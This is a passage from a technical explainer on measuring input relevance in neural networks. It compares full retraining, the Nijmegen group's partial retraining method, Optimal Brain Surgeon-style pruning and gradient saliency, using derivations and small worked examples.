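# Partial retraining as a measure of input relevance in neural networks, compared with saliency methods

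## What it means for an input to matter to a neural network

Input relevance is how much one of a neural network's input variables matters to its predictions. A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to known correct answers. A hospital might train a network on age, blood pressure and forty laboratory test results to predict which patients will return within a month. Even if the network predicts well, a doctor cannot tell from its weights which of the forty tests the hospital could stop ordering. Van de Laar, Gielen and Heskes (1997) point out in *Input selection with partial retraining* that removing irrelevant inputs saves resources, tends to improve predictions on new cases and makes the network easier to interpret.

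Researchers have measured an input's relevance in two broad ways. One is to remove the input and let the network adjust. Partial retraining, which van de Laar, Heskes and Gielen presented in *Partial Retraining* (1999), does this with little computation by refitting an already trained network layer by layer. Saliency methods take the other approach, which is to leave the network unchanged and record how its output responds when the input changes. The two approaches can rank the same inputs very differently, largely because they measure different quantities.

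### A network in symbols

The simplest network that has all the necessary parts has one layer of hidden units between the inputs and the output. Write $x_1, \dots, x_p$ for the inputs. Each hidden unit $j$ first forms a weighted sum of them, its *incoming activity*:

$$a_j = b_j + \sum_{i=1}^{p} w_{ji}\, x_i$$

Here $w_{ji}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, and $b_j$ is a constant, the unit's bias. The unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$, often an S-shaped curve that flattens out at both ends, which gives its *hidden activity* $h_j = \varphi(a_j)$. A second set of weights combines the $m$ hidden activities into the output:

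$$\hat{y} = c + \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\, h_j$$

Training adjusts $w$, $b$, $v$ and $c$ on $n$ examples with known targets $y$ so as to make the error small. The usual error for numerical targets is the mean squared error:

$$E = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(y^{(k)} - \hat{y}^{(k)}\right)^2$$

Deeper networks repeat the hidden step several times.

If $\varphi$ were the identity function, the network would be a linear regression, and the coefficient $\sum_j v_j w_{ji}$ would measure the influence of input $i$. With a nonlinear $\varphi$, no single coefficient does this, and the size of the weights is a poor guide. Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons in *Skeletonization*, a paper from the late 1980s on trimming networks. The effects of large weights can cancel later in the network. The units that receive them may be on the flat part of $\varphi$, where even a large change in a unit's input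 barely changes its output. And a unit whose activity hardly varies does no more than a bias could.

Mozer and Smolensky also demonstrated this with a small network that received four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the target were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Input A alone was enough for perfect performance, but the trained weights followed the correlations, at 3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and about zero, which made B and C seem relevant. When they removed each input in turn, the error rose by 5.36 for A and by close to zero for the other three.

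### Two questions

If we measure how much an input matters by removing it and seeing how much worse the network performs, we must also decide whether the rest of the network may change afterwards. The right choice depends on who will use the measurement.

Suppose a bank uses a network to score loan applications, and an auditor wants to find out whether an applicant's postcode moves the score. The object of the audit is that network, with the weights it has. A new network trained without postcodes might predict defaults just as well, which would tell the bank that it can do without them. It would tell the auditor almost nothing about how the deployed network treats an applicant from the wrong street. The auditor's question is *what does this trained network respond to?*

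Someone who has to choose which variables to collect is in the opposite position. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, worked on such a case. Two randomized trials had tested whether an antibody, VRC01, prevents HIV infection, and the statisticians wanted to see how protection depended on the amino-acid sequence of the virus. There were thousands of sequence features, far too many to analyse, so they needed a shortlist. Using laboratory data on 611 viruses, Williamson and colleagues ranked 13 groups of features by how much each helped to predict whether the antibody neutralizes a virus. They had no particular model to explain; their predictions came from a blend of several learning methods that they chose for accuracy. Their question was *what would be lost if this input were unavailable and the predictor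 could adjust?*

Williamson and colleagues warn that an input of great predictive value can look unimportant because one algorithm makes little use of it. The opposite error, in which an input looks important but adds little predictive value, is at least as easy to make. If a network receives readings from two thermometers in the same room, its output may respond strongly to both, although a network with only one of them would predict equally well. In *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction. They write that replacing an input by its average in a fixed network suits the study of how much a variable affects the model, whereas they aim to learn how much it affects the response, the quantity to be predicted.

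Romero and Sopena (2008) showed this difference experimentally in *Performing Feature Selection With Multilayer Perceptrons*. They used a standard problem, telling apart points on two interleaved spirals, and added thirteen superfluous inputs to the two original coordinates. The network fitted its training examples perfectly by relying heavily on every input, including the noise. Removing any one input without retraining therefore caused large errors, and the choice of which to discard first became, in their description, close to random. Several noisy inputs were ranked as important. This stopped happening when Romero and Sopena trained a new network without each candidate input before measuring the error. On an easier problem with eleven added inputs, the two procedures did equally well, so the difference is not always large.

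### Relevance by full retraining

Williamson and colleagues give the question about loss an exact form. Let $V(f, P_0)$ be the performance of a prediction function $f$ on the population $P_0$ from which the data come, with higher values for better predictions. Let $f_0$ be the best function that may use all the inputs, and $f_{0,-i}$ the best among the functions that ignore input $i$. The importance of input $i$ is then

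$$\psi_i = V(f_0, P_0) - V(f_{0,-i}, P_0)$$

or, in words, the best achievable performance with all inputs minus the best achievable without this one. The value can never be negative, because every function that ignores $x_i$ was already among the candidates for $f_0$.

A two-input example from Gao and colleagues shows what the definition rewards. Let the target be $y = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \text{noise}$, where both inputs have mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and their correlation is $\rho$. Measure performance by the negative of the mean squared error. Without $x_1$, the best a predictor can do is to guess it from $x_2$; the guess is $\rho x_2$, and it misses by a variance of $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$. The importance of $x_1$ is therefore

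$$\psi_1 = \beta_1^2\,(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2$$

With uncorrelated inputs this is $\beta_1^2\sigma^2$. At a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 19% of that value, although $x_1$ enters the formula for $y$ as before. An input's relevance in this sense therefore depends on the other inputs.

How much an input matters also depends on how performance is measured. In a simulation by Williamson and colleagues with a yes-or-no target, the two inputs that mattered had importances of 0.136 and 0.236 when performance was the share of correct answers, and 0.105 and 0.221 when it was the probability of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. The order of the two inputs stayed the same. In the HIV data, the top groups also hardly changed between measures, though their scores changed a great deal. At least in these cases, the choice of measure seems to affect the ranking of inputs less than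 the size of their scores.

Nobody knows the best possible functions $f_0$ and $f_{0,-i}$, so a practitioner has to put trained networks in their place. *Full retraining* does this directly. Train one network on all the inputs, train another from scratch without input $i$, and take the difference in error:

$$R_i = E_{-i} - E$$

Both errors should come from data not used in training. Williamson and colleagues found that flexible learning methods gave misleading importance estimates and confidence intervals when the same data were used for fitting and measuring. Unlike $\psi_i$, the estimate $R_i$ can be negative. With few examples, a useless input gives a network another way to fit noise in the training data, so removing it improves predictions on new cases. Romero and Sopena saw performance improve in this way as they removed inputs one after another.

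The research group SNN Nijmegen also writes, on its *Learning Algorithms* page, that to really measure an input's relevance one should compare networks trained with and without it, but that this soon becomes very time-consuming. Gao and colleagues count $p+1$ trained networks for $p$ inputs. A search that repeatedly drops one input and re-ranks the rest needs a number of networks that grows with the square of $p$. Romero and Sopena averaged over 100 training runs at every step. To choose the first of their fifteen spiral inputs to discard, they needed 100 runs without retraining and 1,500 with it.

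The averaging was necessary because training starts from random weights and can end in different places. In one of Mozer and Smolensky's tests, a network with four hidden units failed to learn its task within 1,000 passes through the data in 17% of runs, though only the starting weights differed. Smaller variations are common. In *Choosing an Optimal Neural Network Size to Aid a Search*, Messer and Kittler trained networks on 25 texture measurements from seismic images, and for some images the test accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. If removing an input lowered accuracy by half a point, that variation would hide the drop. Repeating every training run reduces the noise but multiplies the amount of computation, which was already $p+1$ times that of the original training.

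### Whole datasets and single predictions

Everything so far concerns performance averaged over many cases. An input can matter little on that scale and still decide a particular prediction.

Another of Mozer and Smolensky's toy problems has four on-off inputs, A to D. The correct output is "on" when A and B are both on, or when all four inputs are off. Suppose the sixteen possible cases are equally common. A predictor with all four inputs can get every case right. Without C, the best it can do is fifteen out of sixteen, so the dataset-level relevance of C, in terms of accuracy, is 1/16. Without A, the best it can do is eleven, which gives A a relevance of 5/16. When all four inputs are off, switching C on changes the correct answer, so C is decisive for that prediction. When A and B are both on, C makes no difference. The figure of 1/16 is correct for the dataset, but it doesn't describe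 C's relevance in any of these individual cases.

The bank's auditor may need an answer about the whole dataset, while a rejected applicant who wants to know why needs one about a single case. Full retraining is poorly suited to the applicant's question. One could train two networks, with and without the postcode, and compare their predictions for that person, but the difference would combine the effect of removing the postcode with random variation between the training runs, which could not be reduced by averaging over cases. The comparison also would not explain the decision, because the second network played no part in it. Saliency methods need only the original network and can score the inputs of a single case directly. Averaging these scores over many cases gives a figure for the dataset, but it still describes the network's responses.

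### Two meanings of "saliency"

The word "saliency" causes some confusion because of its history in pruning, which shrinks a trained network by deleting parts of it. There, the saliency of a weight or unit is how much deleting it would harm the network's performance. Messer and Kittler use the word this way in their survey of pruning methods, where a low value means that the part contributes little and can be deleted. Optimal Brain Damage, an early method in their survey, estimates each weight's saliency from second derivatives of the error.

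Mozer and Smolensky preferred the word "relevance" for the same idea. They attached to each unit a gate, a coefficient $\alpha_i$ that multiplies its activity. For an input this changes the incoming activity to

$$a_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ji}\,\alpha_i\, x_i$$

With $\alpha_i = 1$ the network is unchanged, and with $\alpha_i = 0$ the input is removed. Relevance is the error at $\alpha_i = 0$ minus the error at $\alpha_i = 1$. Computing it exactly takes a pass through the training data for every unit, so Mozer and Smolensky approximated it by the slope of the error at $\alpha_i = 1$, with the sign reversed. Both versions keep all the other weights fixed. Mozer and Smolensky retrained their networks only after choosing what to delete. Romero and Sopena reviewed more than 60 papers on selecting inputs for networks of this type and found that very few retrained the network before measuring relevance.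 Partial retraining also retrains before measuring relevance.

In current usage, a saliency map scores every input to one prediction, often as an image in which the brightest pixels are those that most affected the network's answer. Messer and Kittler describe an early example, a 1990 measure by Ruck and colleagues that rated an input by how sharply the outputs changed when the input did. Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, name the two most common families of saliency methods. *Gradient saliency* uses derivatives of the output with respect to the inputs, and *perturbation saliency* replaces, masks or shuffles an input and records the change. Singh and colleagues classify their own method as perturbation, but it refits an approximation of the network after removing the input, so what it measures places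 it with retraining methods.

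## Partial retraining: refitting the network layer by layer without an input

SNN Nijmegen, the research group behind partial retraining, started from the view that full retraining gives the right answer but takes too much computation. Later researchers have also used full retraining as the standard. In *Understanding complex predictive models with Ghost Variables* (2019), Delicado and Peña fitted a network to rental housing prices and scored its inputs by two methods that take little computation. To decide which method had found the inputs that mattered, they removed four inputs, one at a time, and retrained the network after each removal. Although the network had only 16 inputs, 10 hidden units and 181 weights, they call the computation time-consuming, because they had to choose the best training settings again each time.

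The Nijmegen group's shortcut is to approximate full retraining "by fitting the model layer by layer". Much of the work in training a network goes into finding useful hidden units, which are combinations of the inputs from which the output is easy to compute. Full retraining discards these units and searches for them again from random weights, while partial retraining keeps them as a target. Since we already know what each hidden unit should receive, we can find the weights that deliver it by linear regression, which has a direct solution and needs neither a random start nor a long iterative search.

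SNN Nijmegen describes the method in a few sentences, without equations, so the mathematics below is a reconstruction. The first step of the reconstruction is the same least-squares problem that Scalco (2018), in *Feature Selection Using Neural Network Pruning*, sets out for a closely related method.

### The procedure

To find the relevance of input $k$ in a trained network:

1. Run the training examples through the network and record the incoming activity of every hidden unit, and the outputs.
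2. Delete input $k$ and all its connections.
3. Choose new weights from the remaining inputs to the first hidden layer, so that each unit's incoming activity comes as close as possible to the recorded values.
4. Run the examples through the new first layer, and refit the weights of the next layer to the hidden activities that result. Continue in this way up to the output.
5. Measure the error of the refitted network. Its rise above the original error is the relevance of input $k$.

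Then restore the original network and go on to the next input.

Step 3 uses the incoming activities, *before* the nonlinear function $\varphi$, because they are linear in the weights, so least squares has an exact solution. Matching the hidden activities themselves would require an iterative search. However, least squares penalizes errors of the same size in the incoming activity equally, even though an error barely changes a unit's output where $\varphi$ is flat and changes it more where $\varphi$ is steep.

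### What the first refit does

Write $w'_{ji}$ and $b'_j$ for the new weights and bias of hidden unit $j$. Step 3 chooses them to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{examples}}\Big(a_j - b'_j - \sum_{i\neq k} w'_{ji}\,x_i\Big)^2$$

where $a_j$ is the recorded incoming activity. The original network computed $a_j$ as

$$a_j = b_j + \sum_{i\neq k} w_{ji}\,x_i + w_{jk}\,x_k$$

The remaining inputs can reproduce everything in this sum except the last term, simply by keeping their old weights. So the only real problem is to make up for the lost $w_{jk}x_k$, and the best way to do this is to regress $x_k$ on the other inputs. Call the resulting prediction

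$$\hat{x}_k = \gamma_0 + \sum_{i\neq k}\gamma_i\,x_i$$

Since $w_{jk}$ is just a constant multiplier, the best linear approximation to $w_{jk}x_k$ is $w_{jk}\hat{x}_k$. Collecting terms gives the new weights:

$$w'_{ji} = w_{ji} + w_{jk}\,\gamma_i, \qquad b'_j = b_j + w_{jk}\,\gamma_0$$

Each remaining input takes over a share of the missing input's weight, in proportion to its coefficient in the prediction of $x_k$. The first step therefore has the same effect as keeping the old first layer and replacing the missing input with its best linear prediction from the others. Delicado and Peña call such a prediction a "ghost variable". They feed it to the fixed network and compare the outputs, whereas partial retraining builds it into the weights and then adjusts the later layers.

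The coefficients $\gamma_i$ depend only on the inputs, so one regression serves every hidden unit. In networks where every input connects to every hidden unit, Scalco saves computation by solving one regression for the removed input, then multiplying the coefficients by each of that input's outgoing weights. The first step also needs no labels, so someone with 500 labelled patient records and 50,000 unlabelled ones could estimate the $\gamma_i$ from all of them.

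How much damage remains after this step? The new incoming activity differs from the old by $w_{jk}(x_k - \hat{x}_k)$, so its mean squared change is

$$w_{jk}^2\,(1-R_k^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_k)$$

Here $R_k^2$ is the share of the variance of $x_k$ that the other inputs predict. Removing an input can therefore be harmless either because the network gives it little weight or because the other inputs can replace it. If the other inputs predict nothing about $x_k$, all the $\gamma_i$ are zero and $\gamma_0$ is the average of $x_k$. The first step is then just *mean substitution*, which replaces an input by its average value while the network stays fixed.

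For a linear regression, partial retraining consists of only the first step, and it produces the same network as full retraining if the original weights are the least-squares fit to the targets. The residuals of that fit are uncorrelated with every input, so regressing the fitted values on the remaining inputs gives the same coefficients as regressing the targets on them. Any gap between partial and full retraining in a real neural network must therefore come from its nonlinear units or from the original network not having reached its best fit.

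### A three-input example

Take three inputs with mean zero and variance one. The first two, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have a correlation of 0.9, and $x_3$ is independent of both. The network is linear and reproduces its target exactly:

$$\hat{y} = y = x_1 + 0.5\,x_3$$

Now remove $x_1$. Regressing it on the other two inputs gives a coefficient of 0.9 for $x_2$ and zero for $x_3$. The old weight of $x_2$ was zero, and the weight of the removed input was 1, so the new weight of $x_2$ is $0 + 1\times 0.9 = 0.9$. The refitted network computes

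$$\hat{y}' = 0.9\,x_2 + 0.5\,x_3$$

and its mean squared error is the variance of $x_1 - 0.9x_2$, which is $1 - 0.81 = 0.19$. The same calculation for the other inputs gives these results:

| Removed input | Refitted network | Rise in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $0.9x_2 + 0.5x_3$ | 0.19 |
| $x_2$ | $x_1 + 0.5x_3$ | 0 |
| $x_3$ | $x_1$ | 0.25 |

The network gives $x_1$ twice the weight of $x_3$, yet $x_3$ is more relevant because no other input can replace it. Full retraining would give the same result, since the example is linear. The 0.19 is the factor $1-\rho^2$ from the two-input formula of Gao and colleagues.

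### Refitting the later layers

The same idea carries over to the next layer. After the first refit, the hidden units produce new activities $h'_1, \dots, h'_m$ in place of the old $h_1, \dots, h_m$. If the aim is to recover the old output, regress each old activity on all the new ones, and let $g_{lj}$ be the coefficient of $h'_j$ in the prediction of $h_l$. The new output weights are then

$$v'_j = \sum_{l=1}^{m} v_l\,g_{lj}$$

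with a similar correction to the constant $c$. Here the network loses no input, but every hidden signal has become slightly wrong, and the refit replaces each by its best linear prediction from the signals that are left. In a deeper network, the same formula applies at every layer.

A nonlinear example shows why this second refit is useful. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be normally distributed, again with mean zero, variance one and correlation 0.9. The network has one hidden unit, which receives $x_1$ and returns $+1$ if it is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. The output copies the hidden unit and matches the target exactly. When we remove $x_1$, the first step gives the unit an incoming activity of $0.9x_2$, so the unit now returns the sign of $x_2$. The signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in about 86% of cases. In the other 14% the output is wrong by 2, so the mean squared error is 0.57.

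The unit is now less reliable, so its old output weight of 1 is too large. Refitting the output layer lowers the weight to 0.71, which cuts the error to 0.49. The best possible predictor from $x_2$ would change smoothly from $-1$ to $+1$ and have an error of 0.40, but this network's single hard-threshold unit can't produce that curve. Refitting the output layer therefore removes almost half of the avoidable error in this case, and the rest remains after layer-by-layer fitting.

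Partial retraining can overstate an input's relevance but never understate it, provided that the original network was the best possible one and there are enough data to ignore sampling noise. The refitted network is one of many functions that don't use input $k$, so its error can't be lower than that of the best of them. Egmont-Petersen, Talmon and colleagues (1998) used similar reasoning to build a rival set of measures in *Assessing the importance of features for multi-layer perceptrons*. They showed that each measure gives a lower bound on the share of correct answers a classifier could reach if it were rebuilt without the input. In their experiments on artificial classification tasks, a measure they call replaceability gave the tightest bounds, and both replaceability and a second measure, expected influence, ranked the inputs well. Their abstract also describes a way to remove inputs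 while keeping most of the knowledge in the weights, which is close to the Nijmegen group's aim.

### Old outputs or true labels?

Step 4 leaves open whether the last layer is refit to the outputs of the original network or to the true labels $y$ in the training data. SNN Nijmegen's phrase "fitting the model layer by layer" is compatible with either.

It is easy to see when the choice matters. Let $\hat{y}$ be the original output and $\hat{y}'$ the refitted one. The rise in mean squared error is

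$$E' - E = \overline{(\hat{y}-\hat{y}')^2} + 2\,\overline{(y-\hat{y})(\hat{y}-\hat{y}')}$$

where the bars denote averages over the examples. The first term is how far the output has moved. The second depends on whether the original network's mistakes are related to that movement. If the original network has learned all there is to learn, its mistakes are pure noise, the second term averages out to zero, and both versions lead to the same weights given enough data. They also agree at the opposite extreme, where a network has fitted its training labels perfectly, noise included, because outputs and labels are then the same numbers.

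In between, the versions can disagree badly. This happens in the three-input network, $\hat{y} = x_1 + 0.5x_3$, if the true target is $y = x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.5x_3$ and the network never learned to use $x_2$, perhaps because training stopped too early. Its error is 0.09. If we remove $x_2$ and refit to the old outputs, nothing changes and the relevance of $x_2$ is zero. Refitting to the labels instead raises the weight of $x_1$ from 1 to 1.27, because $x_1$ can replace most of the missing contribution of $x_2$, and the error falls to about 0.017. The relevance of $x_2$ is then $-0.073$, which would suggest that the network works better without it. Full retraining would put its relevance at $+0.017$.

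The score is negative because the refit finishes training that the original network had left unfinished, not because $x_2$ was removed. If the refit uses labels, the original network should therefore get the same refit, with all its inputs, before the two errors are compared. Fitting to the old outputs avoids this problem, but the result then depends on what the original network happened to learn, as with the zero for $x_2$.

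In *Pruning Using Parameter and Neuronal Metrics*, a second Nijmegen paper from 1999, Van de Laar and Heskes (1999) judge a pruned network by its distance from the original one. This makes the original network's outputs the more likely target for the last layer in partial retraining, but doesn't settle the question, because the paper describes a different algorithm.

### Removing more than one input

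Partial retraining can be used to select a set of inputs by *backward elimination*, which repeatedly scores every remaining input, removes the least relevant one, and keeps the network refitted without it. The process stops when the error has risen by more than some limit.

Scoring the remaining inputs a second time is essential. In the three-input example, $x_2$ has a relevance of zero and is removed first. No other input can then replace $x_1$, so the relevance of $x_1$ rises from 0.19 to 1. Adding the first scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ would predict an error of 0.19 from removing both, but the actual error is 1.

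In the first layer, the small errors of successive refits don't accumulate. Each refit projects the incoming activities onto the span of the remaining inputs, and projecting onto a larger set of inputs and then onto a subset of it gives the same result as projecting onto the subset directly. Removing fifty inputs one after another therefore gives the same first-layer weights as removing them all at once, provided that the data stay the same and the regressions have unique solutions.

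The computation is manageable as well. Let $C$ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and $P = C^{-1}$ its inverse. By a standard result on regression, all the coefficients needed to replace input $k$ are in one column of $P$, and the part of its variance that the others can't predict is the reciprocal of one entry:

$$\gamma_i = -\frac{P_{ik}}{P_{kk}}, \qquad (1-R_k^2)\,\mathrm{Var}(x_k) = \frac{1}{P_{kk}}$$

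A single matrix inversion gives the first-layer refit for every candidate input. The later layers still need a refit for each candidate, but these refits are regressions on the hidden units, and many networks have far fewer hidden units than inputs.

SNN Nijmegen adds that the method extends trivially from whole inputs to single weights. If we delete only the connection from input $k$ to hidden unit $j$, we apply the correction $w_{jk}\gamma_i$ to that unit's remaining weights and leave all other hidden units unchanged. After several deletions, however, the hidden units no longer share the same inputs. Each then needs its own regression, so we can no longer reduce computation by solving one regression for the whole layer.

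### A similar method and a test on news reports

In 2000, Castellano and Fanelli proposed a similar weight adjustment for selecting inputs. Scalco describes and tests a method of this type. Like the Nijmegen procedure, it removes an input from a trained network and corrects the weights of the remaining inputs so that the hidden units receive nearly what they received before. However, it leaves the later layers unchanged and chooses the next input to remove before doing any refitting.

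Scalco writes that the ideal choice would be the input whose removal leaves the smallest residual after the correction, but rejects this as impractical, because it would mean solving a separate system of equations for every input. The method instead removes the input with the smallest value of

$$\sum_j w_{jk}^2 \sum_{\text{examples}} x_k^2$$

which is roughly the total strength of the signal that the input sends to the hidden layer. Compared with the damage formula for the first refit, this lacks the factor $1-R_k^2$. The rule thus ignores whether other inputs could replace the one in question. On the three-input example, it scores $x_1$ at 1 and $x_3$ at 0.25 per example, the reverse of their order after refitting. Scalco is probably too pessimistic about the cost of the ideal choice, at least for fully connected networks, where the matrix inversion above gives the residuals for all the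 inputs together.

Scalco's first experiment used 11,228 Reuters news reports, each belonging to one of 46 topics. The inputs were the frequencies of the 2,000 most common words. Scalco trained ten networks with 128 hidden units and removed words from each until the loss on held-out validation data had risen by 5%. On average, 388 words (19%) remained. Accuracy on separate test reports fell from 80.6% to 80.1%, with no further training after the weight corrections.

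For comparison, Scalco chose the same number of words with MIFS, a method that needs no network. It picks words one at a time, preferring those that give a lot of information about the topic and repeat little of the information in the words already chosen. New networks trained on these words averaged 77.7%. MIFS mostly followed word frequency, while the pruned networks had also kept some rarer but informative words, such as "Venezuela", "brokerage" and "bankruptcy".

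These figures are good evidence that a network can lose four fifths of its inputs and, with a linear correction to one layer, work almost as well as before. They are weaker evidence that the pruning method chose better words than MIFS did. The pruned networks had learned their hidden units from all 2,000 words, whereas the MIFS networks were trained from scratch on only 388. Some of the gap of two and a half percentage points may come from that difference in training. Training new networks on the words that the pruning method kept would have separated the two explanations. The experiment also did not test removing words without correcting the weights, so it does not show how much the correction contributed. Many of the 2,000 words may have had so little bearing on the topic that the networks would have worked almost as well without the correction.

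### The Nijmegen tests and the rival methods

The Nijmegen group first tested partial retraining on one regression problem and one classification problem. *Input selection with partial retraining* reports that the method correctly separated the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones in both simulations. This is a basic requirement, but Romero and Sopena's spirals experiment showed that scoring inputs without retraining can fail to meet it. Correct separation requires only a gap between the two groups' scores, so a method can pass this test even if its scores differ considerably from those of full retraining or put the relevant inputs in the wrong order.

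Van de Laar and colleagues published a fuller presentation in the *International Journal of Neural Systems* in 1999. In their own summary of the work, the developers at SNN Nijmegen call partial retraining "faster and more robust than other suggestions", but they give no figures. Whether it is faster depends on the method it is compared with. It is certainly faster than training a new network for every input, but it can hardly be faster than mean substitution, which needs one pass through the data and no regression.

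The 1997 paper cites several of the alternatives of the time, among them Garson's method of reading relevance from connection weights and Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method that also adjusts the remaining weights after each deletion. The comparison with Optimal Brain Surgeon is the most instructive, because the two methods are mathematically so close. Optimal Brain Surgeon approximates the network's error near its trained weights by a quadratic function, using the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to all the weights. When it deletes weight $q$, it changes every other weight $i$ by

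$$-\,w_q\,\frac{[H^{-1}]_{iq}}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

This is the first-layer correction of partial retraining, $w_{jk}\gamma_i$, with the Hessian in place of the covariance matrix of the inputs.

The substitution reduces computation. Scalco's news network has about 262,000 weights, so its full Hessian would have almost 70 billion entries, while the covariance matrix of its 2,000 inputs has four million. The original Optimal Brain Surgeon also needed a new inverse for every weight it deleted. Stahlberger and Riedmiller (1996), in *Fast Network Pruning and Feature Extraction by Using the Unit-OBS Algorithm*, reduced this to one inverse per unit. They pointed out that the unit could be an input, which made their algorithm a direct alternative for selecting inputs.

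It may also explain the claim about robustness. The quadratic approximation holds only for small changes to the weights, and deleting an input that the network uses heavily is a large change. The first step of partial retraining doesn't have this limit. Incoming activity is linear in the weights, so the squared mismatch that the method minimizes is exactly quadratic, however large the deleted weight. But partial retraining fits each layer without accounting for the next. Optimal Brain Surgeon can offset a change in one layer with a change in another, and its Hessian reflects which hidden units affect the output.

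Later work from Nijmegen suggests that this is often a good trade. Heskes (2000), in *On "Natural" Learning and Pruning in Multilayered Perceptrons*, studied the Fisher matrix, a relative of the Hessian that measures how strongly a network's predicted probabilities respond to changes in its weights. Heskes replaced the exact matrix with an approximation based on the network's layers and reports that this made pruning more robust. The approximation probably works better because the exact matrix describes the network only locally, and estimating and inverting such a large matrix from limited data adds further errors. Van de Laar and Heskes (1999) had already connected the two lines of work. From a single definition of the distance between networks, they derived one pruning algorithm that measures distance through the weights and another that measures it through the neurons, and found both closely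 related to existing methods such as GOBS, a generalization of Optimal Brain Surgeon.

All these methods start from one trained network, and another training run might have produced a different one. Partial retraining is less sensitive to this difference than the weights are. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ were exact copies of each other. One training run might put all the weight on $x_1$, and another might split it equally, but partial retraining would give both inputs a relevance of zero in either network, since each copy predicts the other perfectly. With a correlation of 0.9, the relevance can vary between training runs. If a network had learned $0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.5x_3$, the relevance of $x_1$, measured by the change in that network's own output, would be 0.12 instead of 0.19.

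Heskes and van de Laar (2000), in *Input selection based on an ensemble*, moved from a single network to an ensemble, a group of networks trained for the same task. The Nijmegen group was already using ensembles to put error bars on predictions, because a prediction is uncertain where the networks disagree. Relevance scores can be uncertain in the same way. If an input scores 0.19 in one network and 0.12 in the next, a small difference between two inputs is weak evidence that one is more relevant. The method requires training the whole ensemble first, though its size need not grow with the number of inputs.

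## Gradient saliency: how the output responds to small changes in an input

Gradient saliency suits the bank's auditor, who has one network to examine. Its derivatives give the rate at which this network's output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay the same. If the relevance scores vary from one trained network to the next, that is a problem for someone choosing which inputs to collect, but not for the auditor.

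The case for this measure is strong. The derivative depends only on the function the deployed network computes, so two networks with different weights but identical outputs get identical scores. Methods that calculate relevance from the weights, such as Garson's, can't guarantee this. The derivative also exists for each individual case, including the rejected applicant's. Calculating it doesn't require deciding what "removing" an input means or running the network on artificial inputs. One forward and one backward pass give the scores of all inputs together (Koenen and Wright, 2024, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*). Masking a 100-by-100-pixel image one pixel at a time would take 10,000 forward passes.

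Researchers have also used gradient methods to find faults in networks. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) applied one to a network that predicts what type of answer a question calls for, and found that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a network for screening molecules, they found that several atoms received identical scores despite being bonded to different neighbours, and traced this to a flaw in the architecture.

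### The input gradient

In the network with one hidden layer, input $i$ can affect the output only through the incoming activities $a_j$. A small change in $x_i$ changes $a_j$ at the rate $w_{ji}$. This changes the hidden activity $h_j$ at the rate $\varphi'(a_j)$, the slope of the nonlinear function at that point, and $h_j$ changes the output at the rate $v_j$. Multiplying the three rates and adding up over the hidden units gives

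$$\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\varphi'(a_j)\,w_{ji}$$

Without the slopes, the derivative is the regression coefficient of a linear network. With a nonlinear $\varphi$, the slopes depend on the case, and so does the derivative. Using the derivative answers two of Mozer and Smolensky's objections to judging inputs by the size of their weights, because effects that cancel later in the network also cancel in the sum, and a unit on the flat part of $\varphi$ adds almost nothing to it.

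Each additional layer adds another set of weights and slopes. The backward pass multiplies these from the output towards the inputs, reusing the intermediate results for all inputs.

### Averaging over a dataset

Researchers were using these derivatives to rank the inputs of small networks in the 1990s, under the name of sensitivity analysis. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2022) describe a current version in *NeuralSens*, a software package for the R language. Let $s_i^{(k)}$ be the derivative for input $i$ on example $k$. The package summarizes it over $n$ examples by its mean, its standard deviation and what Pizarroso and colleagues call its mean squared sensitivity, although their formula takes a square root:

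$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k s_i^{(k)}, \qquad \mathrm{sd}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big(s_i^{(k)}-\bar{s}_i\big)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{rms}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k \big(s_i^{(k)}\big)^2}$$

The mean square of a derivative equals its squared mean plus its variance, so the mean alone can be badly misleading. Suppose a network computes $x_1^2 + x_2$, and both inputs are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative for $x_1$ is $2x_1$, which averages to zero because positive and negative slopes cancel. Its root mean square is 2, compared with 1 for $x_2$. Ranking by the mean would discard $x_1$, which accounts for two thirds of the variance of the output.

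All three measures depend on the units of the inputs. If a network takes income in thousands of euros instead of euros, the derivative becomes a thousand times as large, although the predictions are the same. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore recommend normalizing the inputs first. Partial retraining doesn't depend on units, because its regressions compensate for any change in them.

Networks that predict equally precisely can have different derivatives, because precise predictions determine a network's function only where there are data. With two nearly identical thermometers as inputs, for example, many different pairs of slopes fit the data equally well. Pizarroso and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they write that the derivatives will be the same whatever the training conditions, as long as the network predicts precisely enough.

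### Saturation

A derivative describes small changes, and an input can determine the output without a small change making any difference. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network that has one input and one hidden unit:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

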